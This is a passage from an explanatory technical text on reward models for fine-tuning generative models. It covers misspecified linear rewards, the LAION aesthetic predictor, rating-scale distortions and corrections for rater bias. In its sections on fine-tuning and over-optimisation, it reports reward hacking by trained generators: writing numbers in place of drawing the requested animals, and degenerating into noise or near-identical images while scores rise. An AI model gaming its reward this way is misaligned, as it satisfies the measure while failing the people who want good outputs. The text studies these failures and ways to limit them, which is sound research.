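A linear fit might still be useful if it is only slightly wrong. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) examines misspecified linear bandits, where some weighted sum of the features predicts every output's true average rating to within ε.

The first result, adapted from work by Du and colleagues, shows that finding the best output can take many ratings even when the reward is approximately linear in the features. Suppose one of a million possible outputs deserves a reward of 1 and the rest deserve 0. With 2,764 features, fewer than many language models have in their last hidden layer, every output can have a feature vector of length one that is nearly at right angles to all the others. Using the good output's feature vector as the weights then predicts 1 for that output and between −0.2 and 0.2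 for each of the others, so the linear fit is never off by more than 0.2. But a rating of 0 rules out only the output that was rated, so finding the good one takes about 500,000 ratings on average, even without noise.

The learner can do much better if it accepts a larger shortfall. Lattimore and colleagues prove that about 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen ratings are enough to find an output whose reward is within about

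2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best. With six features and an ε of 0.05 points, the shortfall is at most 0.45 points. With 768 features it could be as much as 4 points, which is nearly half of a scale from 1 to 10.

The error grows because a prediction can combine the errors in many ratings. Suppose a learner collects ratings for d outputs that each have a single, different feature, and every rating is ε higher than the true weighted sum. Each estimated weight is then ε too high, and the prediction for an output with all d features is dε too high. The learner can reduce the factor from d to about √(2d) by collecting ratings for a set of outputs that minimises the largest uncertainty in any prediction.

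Getting much closer to ε can take an extremely large number of ratings. For some sets of 768 features, finding an output within 2ε of the best takes at least 13 billion ratings on average. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) describes the same trade-off in full reinforcement learning, where getting within about ε can require exponentially many sequences of actions.

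When the ratings are noisy, the limit on total regret is, up to a constant,

√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n

The first term grows more slowly than the number of ratings, n, so the average loss from noise shrinks as n grows. The second term grows at least in proportion to n, so more ratings cannot remove the loss caused by using the wrong kind of formula.

These are worst-case results, and the learner may do far better with real features. If the best output has a higher reward than every other output by more than the possible shortfall, the learner will still find it.

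The results also explain why a reward model can pass its tests and still steer a policy toward bad outputs. If the test outputs come from the same distribution as the training outputs, the average squared error is only about d/n + ε², and the number of features does not multiply ε. But a small average error allows large errors on rare outputs, and fine-tuning can find those outputs because it searches for high predicted rewards.

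### The LAION aesthetic predictor

The best-known linear reward for images is the aesthetic predictor from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text as lists of numbers called embeddings. The predictor scores an image by taking a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in its embedding. The published code has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, so together they compute a single linear function.

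LAION's founder, Schuhmann, also tried nonlinear networks, which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. He explains in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022) that he chose the linear model because he preferred the images it ranked highest. The small difference in accuracy suggests that linearity was not the main source of error on the kinds of image in the dataset.

The 176,000 ratings that Black and colleagues report for the predictor cover only one of its three datasets. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) counted 428,632 training images in total.

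| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 210.1 | Members of a photography contest website |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Multiplying the columns gives about 176,000 ratings for SAC and 54 million for all three datasets. Nearly all of them come from AVA's photography website, but the predictor learned from one average score per image, so AVA makes up only 60% of its training examples. Most images in the other two datasets had a single rater.

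The features also leave out information that the raters had. Members of the photography website judged how well a picture suited a contest's theme, and pictures for themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor receives only the image, so it cannot separate the theme from the quality of the photograph. It also cannot check a generated image against its prompt, so it does not lower the score of a beautiful picture that shows the wrong animal.

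Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on two art collections. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. None of 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or more. A policy trained on these scores has a strong incentive to avoid abstraction, even when the user wants an abstract image.

### Fine-tuning on predicted beauty

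Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the predictor as the reward, using their per-step method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. Stable Diffusion's developers had already used the same predictor to select its training images, so the model's pictures scored fairly well even before fine-tuning.

In the first published results, naturalistic animals turned into minimalist black-and-white line drawings. *reproducing the aesthetic experiment* (seashell123, 2023) describes a programmer's attempt to repeat the experiment, which produced no line drawings. The rewards also differed, starting at 5.5, above the 5.1 at which the published curve ended.

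Kevin Black, who led the original work, replied in seashell123's thread that the scorer had been faulty. The team had run it on Google's TPU chips, which multiply numbers at reduced precision by default. This distorted the CLIP embeddings so badly that an ugly meme scored about the same as a beautiful painting. Training still raised the score, even though the scorer was applying correct weights to the wrong features. A rising reward curve shows that the optimiser works, but it doesn't show whether the reward measures what people like.

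With a corrected scorer, the model produced artistic drawings and paintings. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) reports corrected results obtained from DDPO's developers for the whole set of animals, where the score reached 7.4 after 50,000 images. The change in style also carried over to animals outside the training prompts and, to a lesser extent, to everyday objects.

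### Rising scores and worse pictures

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward after the outputs have stopped improving by human standards. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it for images as reward scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse.

Black and colleagues found that the model eventually destroyed any meaningful content in all of their tasks. When larger files earned more reward, the images turned into noise. When another AI model judged whether a picture contained the requested number of animals, the generator learned to write the number instead of drawing that many, as in "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. To get good example images, they used the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

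When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic reward, images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one another. Their method calculates how each change to an image would affect its score and adjusts the generator accordingly. It raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, but it also reached the collapse quickly. Randomly switching off 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training did not prevent the collapse.

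Linearity probably contributes to this collapse, because a weighted sum pushes every image's embedding in the same direction, whatever the prompt, and the push does not weaken as the image gets better. But linearity is not the only cause. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward always produces the single best-scoring output, even if the reward is perfectly accurate.

Scoring a model's outputs with a reward it was not trained on can reveal over-optimisation early. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and monitored the LAION score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the LAION score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. A second reward model is only an approximate check, because it may have some of the same faults as the first.

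Recent work also finds reward hacking in newer systems. According to *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), CLIP-based preference rewards and fixed rules, such as checks for legible text, are prone to reward hacking because they overfit to particular biases. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined aesthetic and preference rewards separately from rewards for matching the prompt, and found that both groups contributed to reward hacking. Across a range of reward models, training led to images that scored highly despite visible artifacts. Most newer preference rewards learn from comparisons, so replacing ratings with comparisons does not remove the risk.

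### Limiting over-optimisation

The simplest remedies limit how far the policy moves. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on one preference model and measured how well the gains carried over to another. They compared stopping early, adding a KL penalty, and shrinking the learned changes to the generator's weights after training. Shrinking worked best, and it takes only one training run, whereas each strength of KL penalty tested requires a separate run.

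These methods leave the reward's errors in place, but richer features can correct some of them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a general preference score with separate scores for including what the prompt asks for and for leaving out unwanted additions. It also penalises known forms of reward hacking, though such a penalty can only target faults that someone has already noticed.

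Combining several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that these ensembles only partly prevented reward hacking, which makes sense if the models all overlook the same artifacts. Adding a small reward model trained to detect artifacts made the images significantly more realistic.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) compares every pair of images generated for a prompt and rewards each image by the share of comparisons it wins. This is meant to stop training from exaggerating tiny differences in score. But if the judge orders three nearly identical images consistently, their win rates are 0, 0.5 and 1, and subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives the same −1.22, 0 and 1.22 as before. Any improvement therefore has to come from the judge being more accurate or less consistent about near-ties.

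Training a reward model on recent judgements addresses the mismatch between old training data and new outputs. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* trained its preference model on about 5 million comparisons of images from more than 100 generators, collected up to June 2026. The model is therefore up to date when fine-tuning begins, but during training the policy can still start to generate images unlike those in the comparisons. *The Image as Its Own Reward* instead uses adversarial training, in which the reward model keeps learning as the generator changes. It also uses features from a general-purpose vision model.

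Fresh ratings only partly fix the problem in the letter example. Suppose the developer collects new ratings from the policy that writes mixed letters 47% of the time, refits the weighted sum and trains again from the reference model. The share of mixed letters falls to 37%, and the average rating rises from 3.4 to 3.8. But the share of all-casual letters, which the rater gave a 4, falls to 6%, because the formula can avoid mixed letters only by favouring formality. Training on the actual ratings would give an average of 4.5, and a linear reward can match that only if the developer adds the missing feature.

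## Whether the steps on a rating scale are equal

Adding the missing feature to the letter example makes the formula fit the ratings, but the ratings may still be a distorted measure of quality. Linearity in the features is an assumption about how quality depends on the output. Treating the steps on the scale as equal requires a separate assumption that the rating is a linear function of quality.

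Equal steps and linear quality are separate assumptions, and either can fail alone, but unequal steps can also make linear quality look nonlinear. Suppose an answer's quality starts at 0 and each of two virtues adds 0.3. If the rater reports the square of the quality, the ratings are 0 with neither virtue, 0.09 with one and 0.36 with both. The second virtue seems to add three times as much as the first, and no weighted sum of the two virtues fits the ratings.

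### Ordinal and interval scales

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in what is measured. For example, going from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 25 to 30. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like the finishing places in a race, where the winner may be a second or an hour ahead. A star rating has no fixed unit to make each step equal, unlike the amount of money a person would pay for a better output.

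If ratings are only ordinal, their numbers are labels that show only order. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that a researcher could replace the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. But the replacement can change which model has the higher average. If one model's two outputs are rated 3 and 3 and another's are rated 1 and 4, the first model has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. With the new labels, the second does, 8.5 to 7.

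Most of the methods described so far average ratings in some way, including reward models trained with squared error, REINFORCE, and its usual baselines.

Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether it is legitimate to average ordinal ratings. According to Syiem and Velloso, some defend it for the total of several related questions, but there is wide agreement against it for a single question, such as a star rating. Yet in 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, they counted 84 t-tests and 71 analyses of variance, which compare averages, on ordinal data. They found only 10 uses of the models they recommend, which use the order of the ratings without assuming equal steps.

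Researchers who work on generated text also usually treat the steps on a rating scale as equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey of 38 papers that used Likert scales, of which 31 did this and only one gave a reason. They describe the problem in terms from economics, where ordinal utility only ranks outcomes. Cardinal utility also measures the distances between outcomes, and only cardinal utility can be averaged.

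Rounding can put models in the wrong order even if the steps are equal. Suppose a rater rounds quality up to the next whole number. One model's two outputs both have a quality of 3.0 and receive 3 and 3. Another model's outputs have qualities of 2.1 and 3.1 and receive 3 and 4, so the worse model gets the higher average rating. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that rounding of this kind can reverse the order only if the models' average qualities differ by less than one step. They recommend continuous scales, which remove the rounding, but a rater can still move a slider by unequal distances for equal improvements.

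Unequal steps do not always change a conclusion. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compares seven-point ratings of summaries with rankings of the same systems, and the two methods gave compatible orderings. Another problem is that most ratings for repetition were 7, the highest score, so differences among the best summaries hardly showed.

### When an order-preserving distortion matters

If the only aim is to find the best output for one prompt, any distortion of the scale that keeps the ratings in order is harmless, because the best output still has the highest rating. The same is true across many prompts if the policy can freely choose its output for each one.

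In practice, a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves one answer may make another worse. The developer then has to weigh the gain against the loss, which depends on how large each one is. For example, model A might have a quality of 0.6 on each of two prompts, while model B has 1.0 on one and 0.1 on the other.

| | Quality on prompt 1 | Quality on prompt 2 | Mean quality | Mean if the rater reports the square |
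|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.505 |

Model A is better on average, but model B has the higher average rating. The rater orders the answers to each prompt correctly, so checking the order prompt by prompt would not reveal the problem. Collecting more ratings would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

A KL penalty makes the distances between ratings matter even for a single prompt. With ratings of 2, 3 and 5 and β = 1, the best policy in the earlier example gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 9%, 15% and 75%. If the rater finds B closer to C and gives it a 4, the ranking stays the same, but the probabilities become 7%, 33% and 60%, and no value of β would restore the original ones.

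Standardising the ratings does not correct for unequal steps either, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note. If B is rated 3 and the other two outputs are rated 2 and 5, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives B a value of −0.27. If B is rated 4 instead, its value is +0.27. A training method that uses these values as weights, as GRPO does, would make B less likely in the first case and more likely in the second.

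#### Choosing the distances deliberately

If any increasing transformation of a reward keeps the order, a developer can ask which one gives the best policy. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, answer by defining the goal first. They want the policy to produce what the reference model would produce if someone kept only its good outputs. That policy's probability for output y is proportional to

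π₀(y) × P(good | y)

When the KL penalty has weight β = 1, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) e^(r(y)). If the reward r(y) is the log of the probability that output y is good, this policy equals the original model π₀ conditioned on the output being good. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that reward is the log of the probability of a thumbs up.

Suppose one output gets a thumbs up 90% of the time and another 45%. Three natural ways to define the reward rank them in the same order but lead to very different policies.

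| Reward | Difference between the outputs | Factor by which training multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of thumbs up | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| Log of the share | 0.69 | 2 |
| Log-odds of a thumbs up | 2.40 | 11 |

A typical reward model trained on such labels outputs log-odds as its raw score, so a developer could easily use them without noticing that there was a choice. Log-odds exaggerate differences among outputs that are already good. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the slightly better response by 10, while fine-tuning on the log-probabilities multiplies them by only 1.01.

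Adding up scores for several qualities, as the HelpSteer2 reward does, also depends on the distances between steps on the scale. If the scores are log-odds, a response with a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities gets the same total as one with chances of 45% and 99%. Using log-probabilities instead gives the first response a higher total, and training then multiplies its odds relative to the second by 1.8.

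Wang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and harmlessness with PPO. For helpfulness, a response counted as good if it scored above the 85th percentile of responses from the model before PPO. At a given KL divergence, models trained on the transformed rewards won more comparisons than models trained on the raw ones, according to two AI judges. The experiment shows that the spacing of rewards affects a language model, but it does not measure the distortion in human ratings, because the reward models had learned from comparisons.

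Quantile rewards, such as those in QRPO, do not depend on the distances between ratings, so they remove any distortion from unequal steps within a prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that its calibrated reward also stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the original reward. The spacing between rewards then depends on how often the reference model produces each output, which need not match how much better people find it.

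### A mathematical model of distorted ratings

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, study what distortion does to a learner with a fixed set of ratings. Earlier models wrote a rating as the true reward plus a constant bias for each output plus noise. Such a bias can give a worse output the higher average rating, and then no amount of data helps. Ji and colleagues instead write the rating as

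h(r, ε)

where r is the true reward, between 0 and R, and ε is normal noise with mean zero and variance σ². The function h can be almost anything, so the noise may grow with the reward or interact with it. Averaging over the noise gives h̄(r), the rating that an output of quality r receives on average. They impose three conditions:

- h̄ is strictly increasing, stays between 0 and R, and equals 0 at r = 0. The average rating therefore keeps the order.
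- The noise is symmetric around the average rating and is a polynomial in ε. A high degree allows occasional extreme ratings.
- h̄ is not too drastic. There must be constants C₁ and C₂ such that, for any r₁ ≥ r₂, h̄⁻¹(r₁) − h̄⁻¹(r₂) ≤ C₁ h̄⁻¹(r₁ − r₂) and h̄(r₁) − h̄(r₂) ≤ C₂ h̄(r₁ − r₂).

In the main example, rewards range from 0 to 1 and h(r, ε) = r² + r²ε|ε|, so the average rating is the square of the reward. Squaring widens the gaps near the top of the scale and narrows those near the bottom. The gap between rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 grows from 0.1 to 0.17, while the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03.

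The learner averages each output's ratings, subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of ratings grows, and chooses the output with the highest result. Its shortfall is the true reward of the best output minus that of the output it chooses.

#### A shortfall that does not shrink

The first result concerns partial coverage, where the ratings include the best output but may omit others. Ji and colleagues prove that, for any large enough number of ratings, there is a problem in which the learner's expected shortfall is a constant fraction of R.

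In the proof, the learner has n ratings and n² possible outputs. With 1,000 ratings there are a million outputs, and about 500 of the ratings go to the best one. The other 500 are spread so thinly that most rated outputs have just one rating. Each rating is noisy, so a poor output can get a high rating by chance, and one such output is enough to mislead the learner.

The penalty prevents this if the noise is normal, but not if it has the form ε|ε|, where ε is normal. In 500 draws from a normal distribution, the largest is typically about three standard deviations above the mean. With ε|ε| noise, the same draw is about five standard deviations above the mean. The penalty is based only on the variance, so it is too small for such extreme values.

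The constant shortfall therefore comes from extreme noise and rarely rated outputs, not from the distortion in h̄. Ji and colleagues show that when the shape of the noise is known, a larger penalty can be set so that the shortfall shrinks with more data. Star ratings are less dangerous than the theorem allows because they can't fall outside the scale, so a penalty based on the scale's full width would be enough. Rarely rated outputs, however, are normal for a language model, which seldom writes the same long text twice.

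#### A shortfall that shrinks slowly

The second result assumes full coverage, with every output rated equally often. Here the distortion does matter. Up to a constant, the stated lower limit on the shortfall is

h̄⁻¹(√(V/n))

where V is an upper limit on the variance of a rating. If h̄ squares the reward, its inverse is a square root, so the shortfall falls only as n^(−1/4). Halving it then takes 16 times as many ratings, compared with 4 times for undistorted ratings, where it falls as n^(−1/2).

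The proof for squared ratings has a gap because squaring violates the paper's third condition. For rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the left side of the second inequality is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 and h̄(0.1) is 0.01, a ratio of 11. For 0.51 and 0.50, the ratio is 101, and it keeps growing as the rewards get closer, so no constant C₂ is large enough. The proof also uses two outputs with rewards near 0.5, where squaring hardly changes the difference between them.

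The slow rate does occur near a reward of zero if the noise has a fixed size. Suppose each output has 100 ratings and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the difference between two average ratings has a standard error of about 0.014. The average ratings of outputs with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 are 0.11 apart, which is easy to detect, but those of outputs with rewards of 0.1 and 0 are only 0.01 apart, which is less than the standard error. In the paper's example the noise also shrinks near zero, so even these two outputs would be easier to tell apart than the limit suggests.

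Squared ratings therefore slow learning mainly among poor outputs. Similarly, a rater who gives good outputs nearly equal ratings slows learning among good outputs. If an output with reward r gets an average rating of 1 − (1 − r)², rewards of 0.9 and 1 produce ratings of 0.99 and 1. This is probably the more serious problem for fine-tuning, because a capable model mostly produces good outputs and training has to favor the best of them.

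#### Whether comparisons escape the distortion

Ji and colleagues then compare ratings with pairwise comparisons. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, the shortfall shrinks as n^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, even with partial coverage. But the constant in front grows with e^(R√(SA)), where S is the number of prompts and A the number of outputs per prompt. With R = 1 and only 100 prompt-output combinations, this factor is about 22,000.

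The first case is also uneven, because h̄ distorts the ratings but not the choices. Ji and colleagues therefore analyse a second case in which the same h̄ affects both, so the chance of preferring one output depends on h̄(r₁) − h̄(r₂). With one prompt, two outputs, ordinary noise in the ratings and average ratings between 0 and 1, comparisons lose their advantage. According to their theorem, the number of ratings needed to find the better output is less than 0.25σ² times the number of comparisons, so ratings need less data whenever σ² is below 4.

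Calculating the sampling errors directly gives a ratio of about σ² for outputs of similar quality. This is less favourable to ratings, but the conclusion still holds for any plausible rater. If a rater is typically off by one star on a five-star scale, σ is 0.25 and the ratio is about 6%.

Much of this advantage comes from how the theorem models the comparisons. When average ratings lie between 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a person prefers a perfect output to a worthless one only 73% of the time. Real people would probably choose the better output far more often, which would make each comparison more informative. The result shows that comparisons aren't automatically better than ratings, but it doesn't establish how many ratings a comparison is worth in practice.

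Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons have succeeded in practice because people make them with less bias and noise. This explanation is reasonable, but their paper contains no experiments, so it remains a hypothesis.

### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression learns the steps of the scale instead of assuming them. It gives each output a continuous score s, and divides the line on which s lies into intervals, one for each possible rating. The boundaries between the intervals are thresholds, written ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on. The most common version makes the chance of a rating of k or lower

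P(rating ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − s)

where σ is the logistic function. This is the cumulative link model that Syiem and Velloso recommend. Suppose a rater gives five stars reluctantly, and the thresholds are −2, −1, 0 and 3. A wide interval, from 0 to 3, then belongs to four stars.

| Score s | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 23% | 23% | 25% | 2% | 2.5 |
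| 1 | 5% | 7% | 15% | 61% | 12% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 45% | 50% | 4.4 |

The scores rise in equal steps of 2, but the mean rating rises by 1.2 and then by only 0.7. A reward model trained with squared error would learn the mean ratings, so it would undervalue the second improvement. Ordinal regression fits the scores and thresholds that make the observed ratings most probable, and uses the score s as the reward.

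The method still has to assume that the rater's noise is equally large everywhere on the s scale, so that the noise can serve as the unit of distance. Without noise, ratings would show only which interval each output lies in.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model places every training example in the correct interval, doubling all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. In that case there is no finite solution, so the paper adds a penalty on large thresholds. The strength of that penalty influences the scale of the rewards, which changes the effect of β during fine-tuning.

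A developer could avoid part of this problem by combining ordinal regression with the rule from Wang and colleagues. If "good" means at least four stars, the output with a score of 1 has a 73% chance of being good, and the output with a score of 3 has a 95% chance. With β = 1, using the log of this probability as the reward would multiply the odds of the better output by 1.3, compared with 7.4 for using s itself. The developer has to choose where "good" begins, but the reward no longer depends on the unit of s.

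#### Tests on language reward models

Afsharrad and colleagues give the formula for single ratings but test it on graded comparisons, so the score s in their tests is the difference between two rewards. People chose one of seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Earlier methods set the steps between levels by hand. Llama 2's developers, for example, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four strengths of preference.

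The reward models were trained from three language models of seven or eight billion parameters, on two datasets, and each was evaluated on two benchmarks. The main version of ordinal regression had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 tests. The hand-set methods scored highest in four, and another ordinal method in one. Ordinal regression therefore improved the ability to choose the better response, but not consistently.

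Learned thresholds helped more in predicting how strong a preference was. On held-out HelpSteer2 data, the model's prediction was within one level of the human label for 72.5% of pairs, compared with 48.7% for the best of the older methods, which had thresholds fitted after training. Shifting every training label by one level hardly affected the RewardBench score, because the thresholds could shift too. Afsharrad and colleagues did not fine-tune a policy with these rewards, so they did not test whether better-measured distances lead to better outputs.

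Another approach is to define the steps before collecting labels. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. The label then has a number with a clear meaning, provided annotators can estimate what other people think.

### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for simulated robots. A person watches a one- or two-second video clip and assigns it to a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". A reward model predicts a reward for each moment, adds these up over the clip, and rescales the totals to between 0 and 1.

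The boundaries between the classes come from how often the person uses each one. Suppose someone calls five clips bad, three neutral and two good. The method sorts the ten predicted totals and puts one boundary between the fifth and sixth and the other between the eighth and ninth. A person who rarely says "good" thus gets a high boundary for that class, and nothing requires the classes to be equally wide. Training then raises the predicted probability of the class the person chose. For a total R̃ and a class with boundaries B and B′, this probability is proportional to

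e^(−k(R̃ − B)(R̃ − B′))

where k reflects how noisy the labels are. The exponent is positive only between the two boundaries and largest midway between them.

The researchers recruited 20 people, who each spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons for one of three simulated robots. They gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. On the two tasks with a measurable goal, the robots trained on ratings performed about as well as, or better than, those trained on comparisons. But the rating scale had only two classes, so the study provides little evidence about unequal steps.

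In a smaller test, one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot using two to eight classes, and the method did better with three to seven than with two or eight. This suggests that a few extra classes help until the rater can no longer tell them apart, though the evidence comes from one expert and three runs per setting.

#### R4

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, criticise this method for pulling every prediction towards the middle of its class. Two clips rated "good" may differ in quality, and the person's true reward function might not minimise the training loss. Their alternative, R4, has no class boundaries.

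At each step, R4 takes one clip from every class, predicts each clip's total reward, and ranks the predictions from 0 upwards. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump when two predictions change places, so R4 uses a smoothed version that allows gradient training.

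Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that put clips from different classes in the right order. The proof assumes that the person rates without noise, so they never put a better clip in a lower class.

On four of six simulated robot tasks with computer-generated ratings, R4 reached higher final performance than all four competing methods. The researchers also recruited eight people, who each rated 100 clips for one or both of two robots and chose how many classes to use. They used between 4 and 12, and some put only one clip in a class. Despite these differences, R4 learned faster and reached higher performance than White and colleagues' method on both tasks. The researchers measured performance with the simulator's built-in reward, which need not match what each participant wanted.

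Neither robot method was tested on text or images, and R4's theorem leaves a problem for generative models. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three outputs fit R4's loss as well as rewards of 0, 1 and 100. In a robot task, one reward function has to fit the ratings of many overlapping clips, which limits the possible distances between rewards. When each complete output has its own reward, the order of the ratings doesn't determine these distances, but a KL-penalised policy would depend on them.

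## How consistent raters are and how scores are corrected

Ordinal regression can learn the steps of one scale, but different people use the same scale differently, and one person's use of it may change from day to day. Intra-rater reliability is a rater's agreement with their own earlier ratings, and inter-rater reliability is the agreement between different raters.

A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It does not show why raters disagree. If one person scores three outputs 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, they agree on how much the outputs differ in quality, but the version of alpha for numerical scores is 0.55.

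### The parts of a rating

A simple model splits a person's rating s of one output into five parts around the output's quality q, meaning the score that raters would give it on average:

s = b + aq + c + d + e

- The *offset*, b, is the rater's leniency. A lenient person scores everything higher.
- The *slope*, a, is the rater's spread. Someone with a slope of 2 turns a one-point difference in quality into two points.
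- *Drift and context*, c, covers fatigue, changing standards and the influence of the outputs rated just before.
- *Disagreement*, d, is the extent to which this person truly values this output more or less than others do.
- *Random noise*, e, changes each time the person rates the same output.

More data removes some of these parts but not others.

| Part | More ratings by the same person | Ratings by more people |
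|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Averages out | Averages out |
| Offset and slope | Remain | Average to typical values if raters get outputs at random |
| Drift and context | Average out only if the circumstances vary | Average out if each person sees a different random order |
| Disagreement | Remains | The mean becomes precise, but people still disagree |

Suppose random noise has a standard deviation of 1 star, and raters' offsets (how lenient or harsh each person is) have a standard deviation of 0.5 stars. The average of 100 ratings by one person is then typically off by 0.51 stars, almost all because of that person's offset, while the average of one rating from each of 100 people is typically off by only 0.11 stars.

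Developers rarely collect 100 ratings of one output. Instead, a reward model averages over ratings of similar outputs, which cancels out differences in raters' leniency if leniency is unrelated to which outputs people rate. But if lenient people rate more of the long answers, the reward model will learn to score long answers higher.

### A lenient rater and a strict one

Output A has a true quality of 3, and output B has a true quality of 3.5. A lenient rater who adds 1 to every score sees only A and gives it a 4, while a strict rater who subtracts 0.5 sees only B and gives it a 3, so the worse output gets the higher reward. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and β is 1, fine-tuning on accurate ratings would raise B's share to 62%, but these ratings lower it to 27%.

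As with the earlier rater who became stricter partway through, the offsets would have cancelled if both outputs had been scored by the same standard. It therefore helps to have one person score all the outputs for a prompt, although this does not remove differences in slope. A rater whose scores have twice the usual spread doubles every gap between outputs, which has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

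A developer who knows how far each rater's scores run high or low can subtract these offsets from the scores of 4 and 3 to recover 3 and 3.5. A developer who doesn't know the offsets can't infer them from these two scores alone, because two accurate raters would also give 4 and 3 if A were the better output. Estimating each rater's leniency requires other ratings by the same person.

### Standardising each person's scores

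The usual correction converts each rating to a z-score:

z = (s − m) / v

where m is the mean of that rater's scores and v is their standard deviation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, standardised translation scores in this way, as did Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler in their reliability study. If the lenient rater's scores average 4, the strict rater's average 2.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1, then A gets a z-score of 0 and B gets 0.5. The order and the gap are right again.

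This works only if both raters scored outputs of similar quality. Two perfectly accurate raters would still give different average scores if one saw three outputs from a weak model and the other saw three from a strong model.

| | True quality and rating | z-scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1, 2, 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Strong model | 3, 4, 5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

After standardisation, the models look equally good. The weak model's best output, a 3, now has a higher reward than the strong model's 4. Collecting more ratings under the same arrangement would not help. The developer has to assign outputs to raters at random, or have everyone rate some of the same outputs.

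PRISM participants rated responses from about 14 of the 21 chatbots on average, and each conversation continued with the chatbot that had scored highest in the first round. A participant who happened to get a good chatbot therefore kept seeing its responses, which raised their average rating even if they were no more lenient than others.

Means and standard deviations based on a few ratings are also unreliable. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, programme chair of a major machine learning conference in 2012, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful".

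### Offsets, slopes and shrinkage

A better correction takes into account what each person rated. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, compares people's ratings with a shared reward model's predictions r̂ and fits a line for each person:

s = a r̂ + b + noise

This method does not make a rater look lenient for having seen good outputs, because the reward model predicted high scores for those outputs. With accurate predictions, both raters in the table above would have an offset of 0 and a slope of 1. The method depends on those predictions, so if the reward model overrates long answers, raters who saw many of them will look strict. Once a developer has the line, they can convert a rating s to the common scale with (s − b)/a, where b is the offset and a is the slope.

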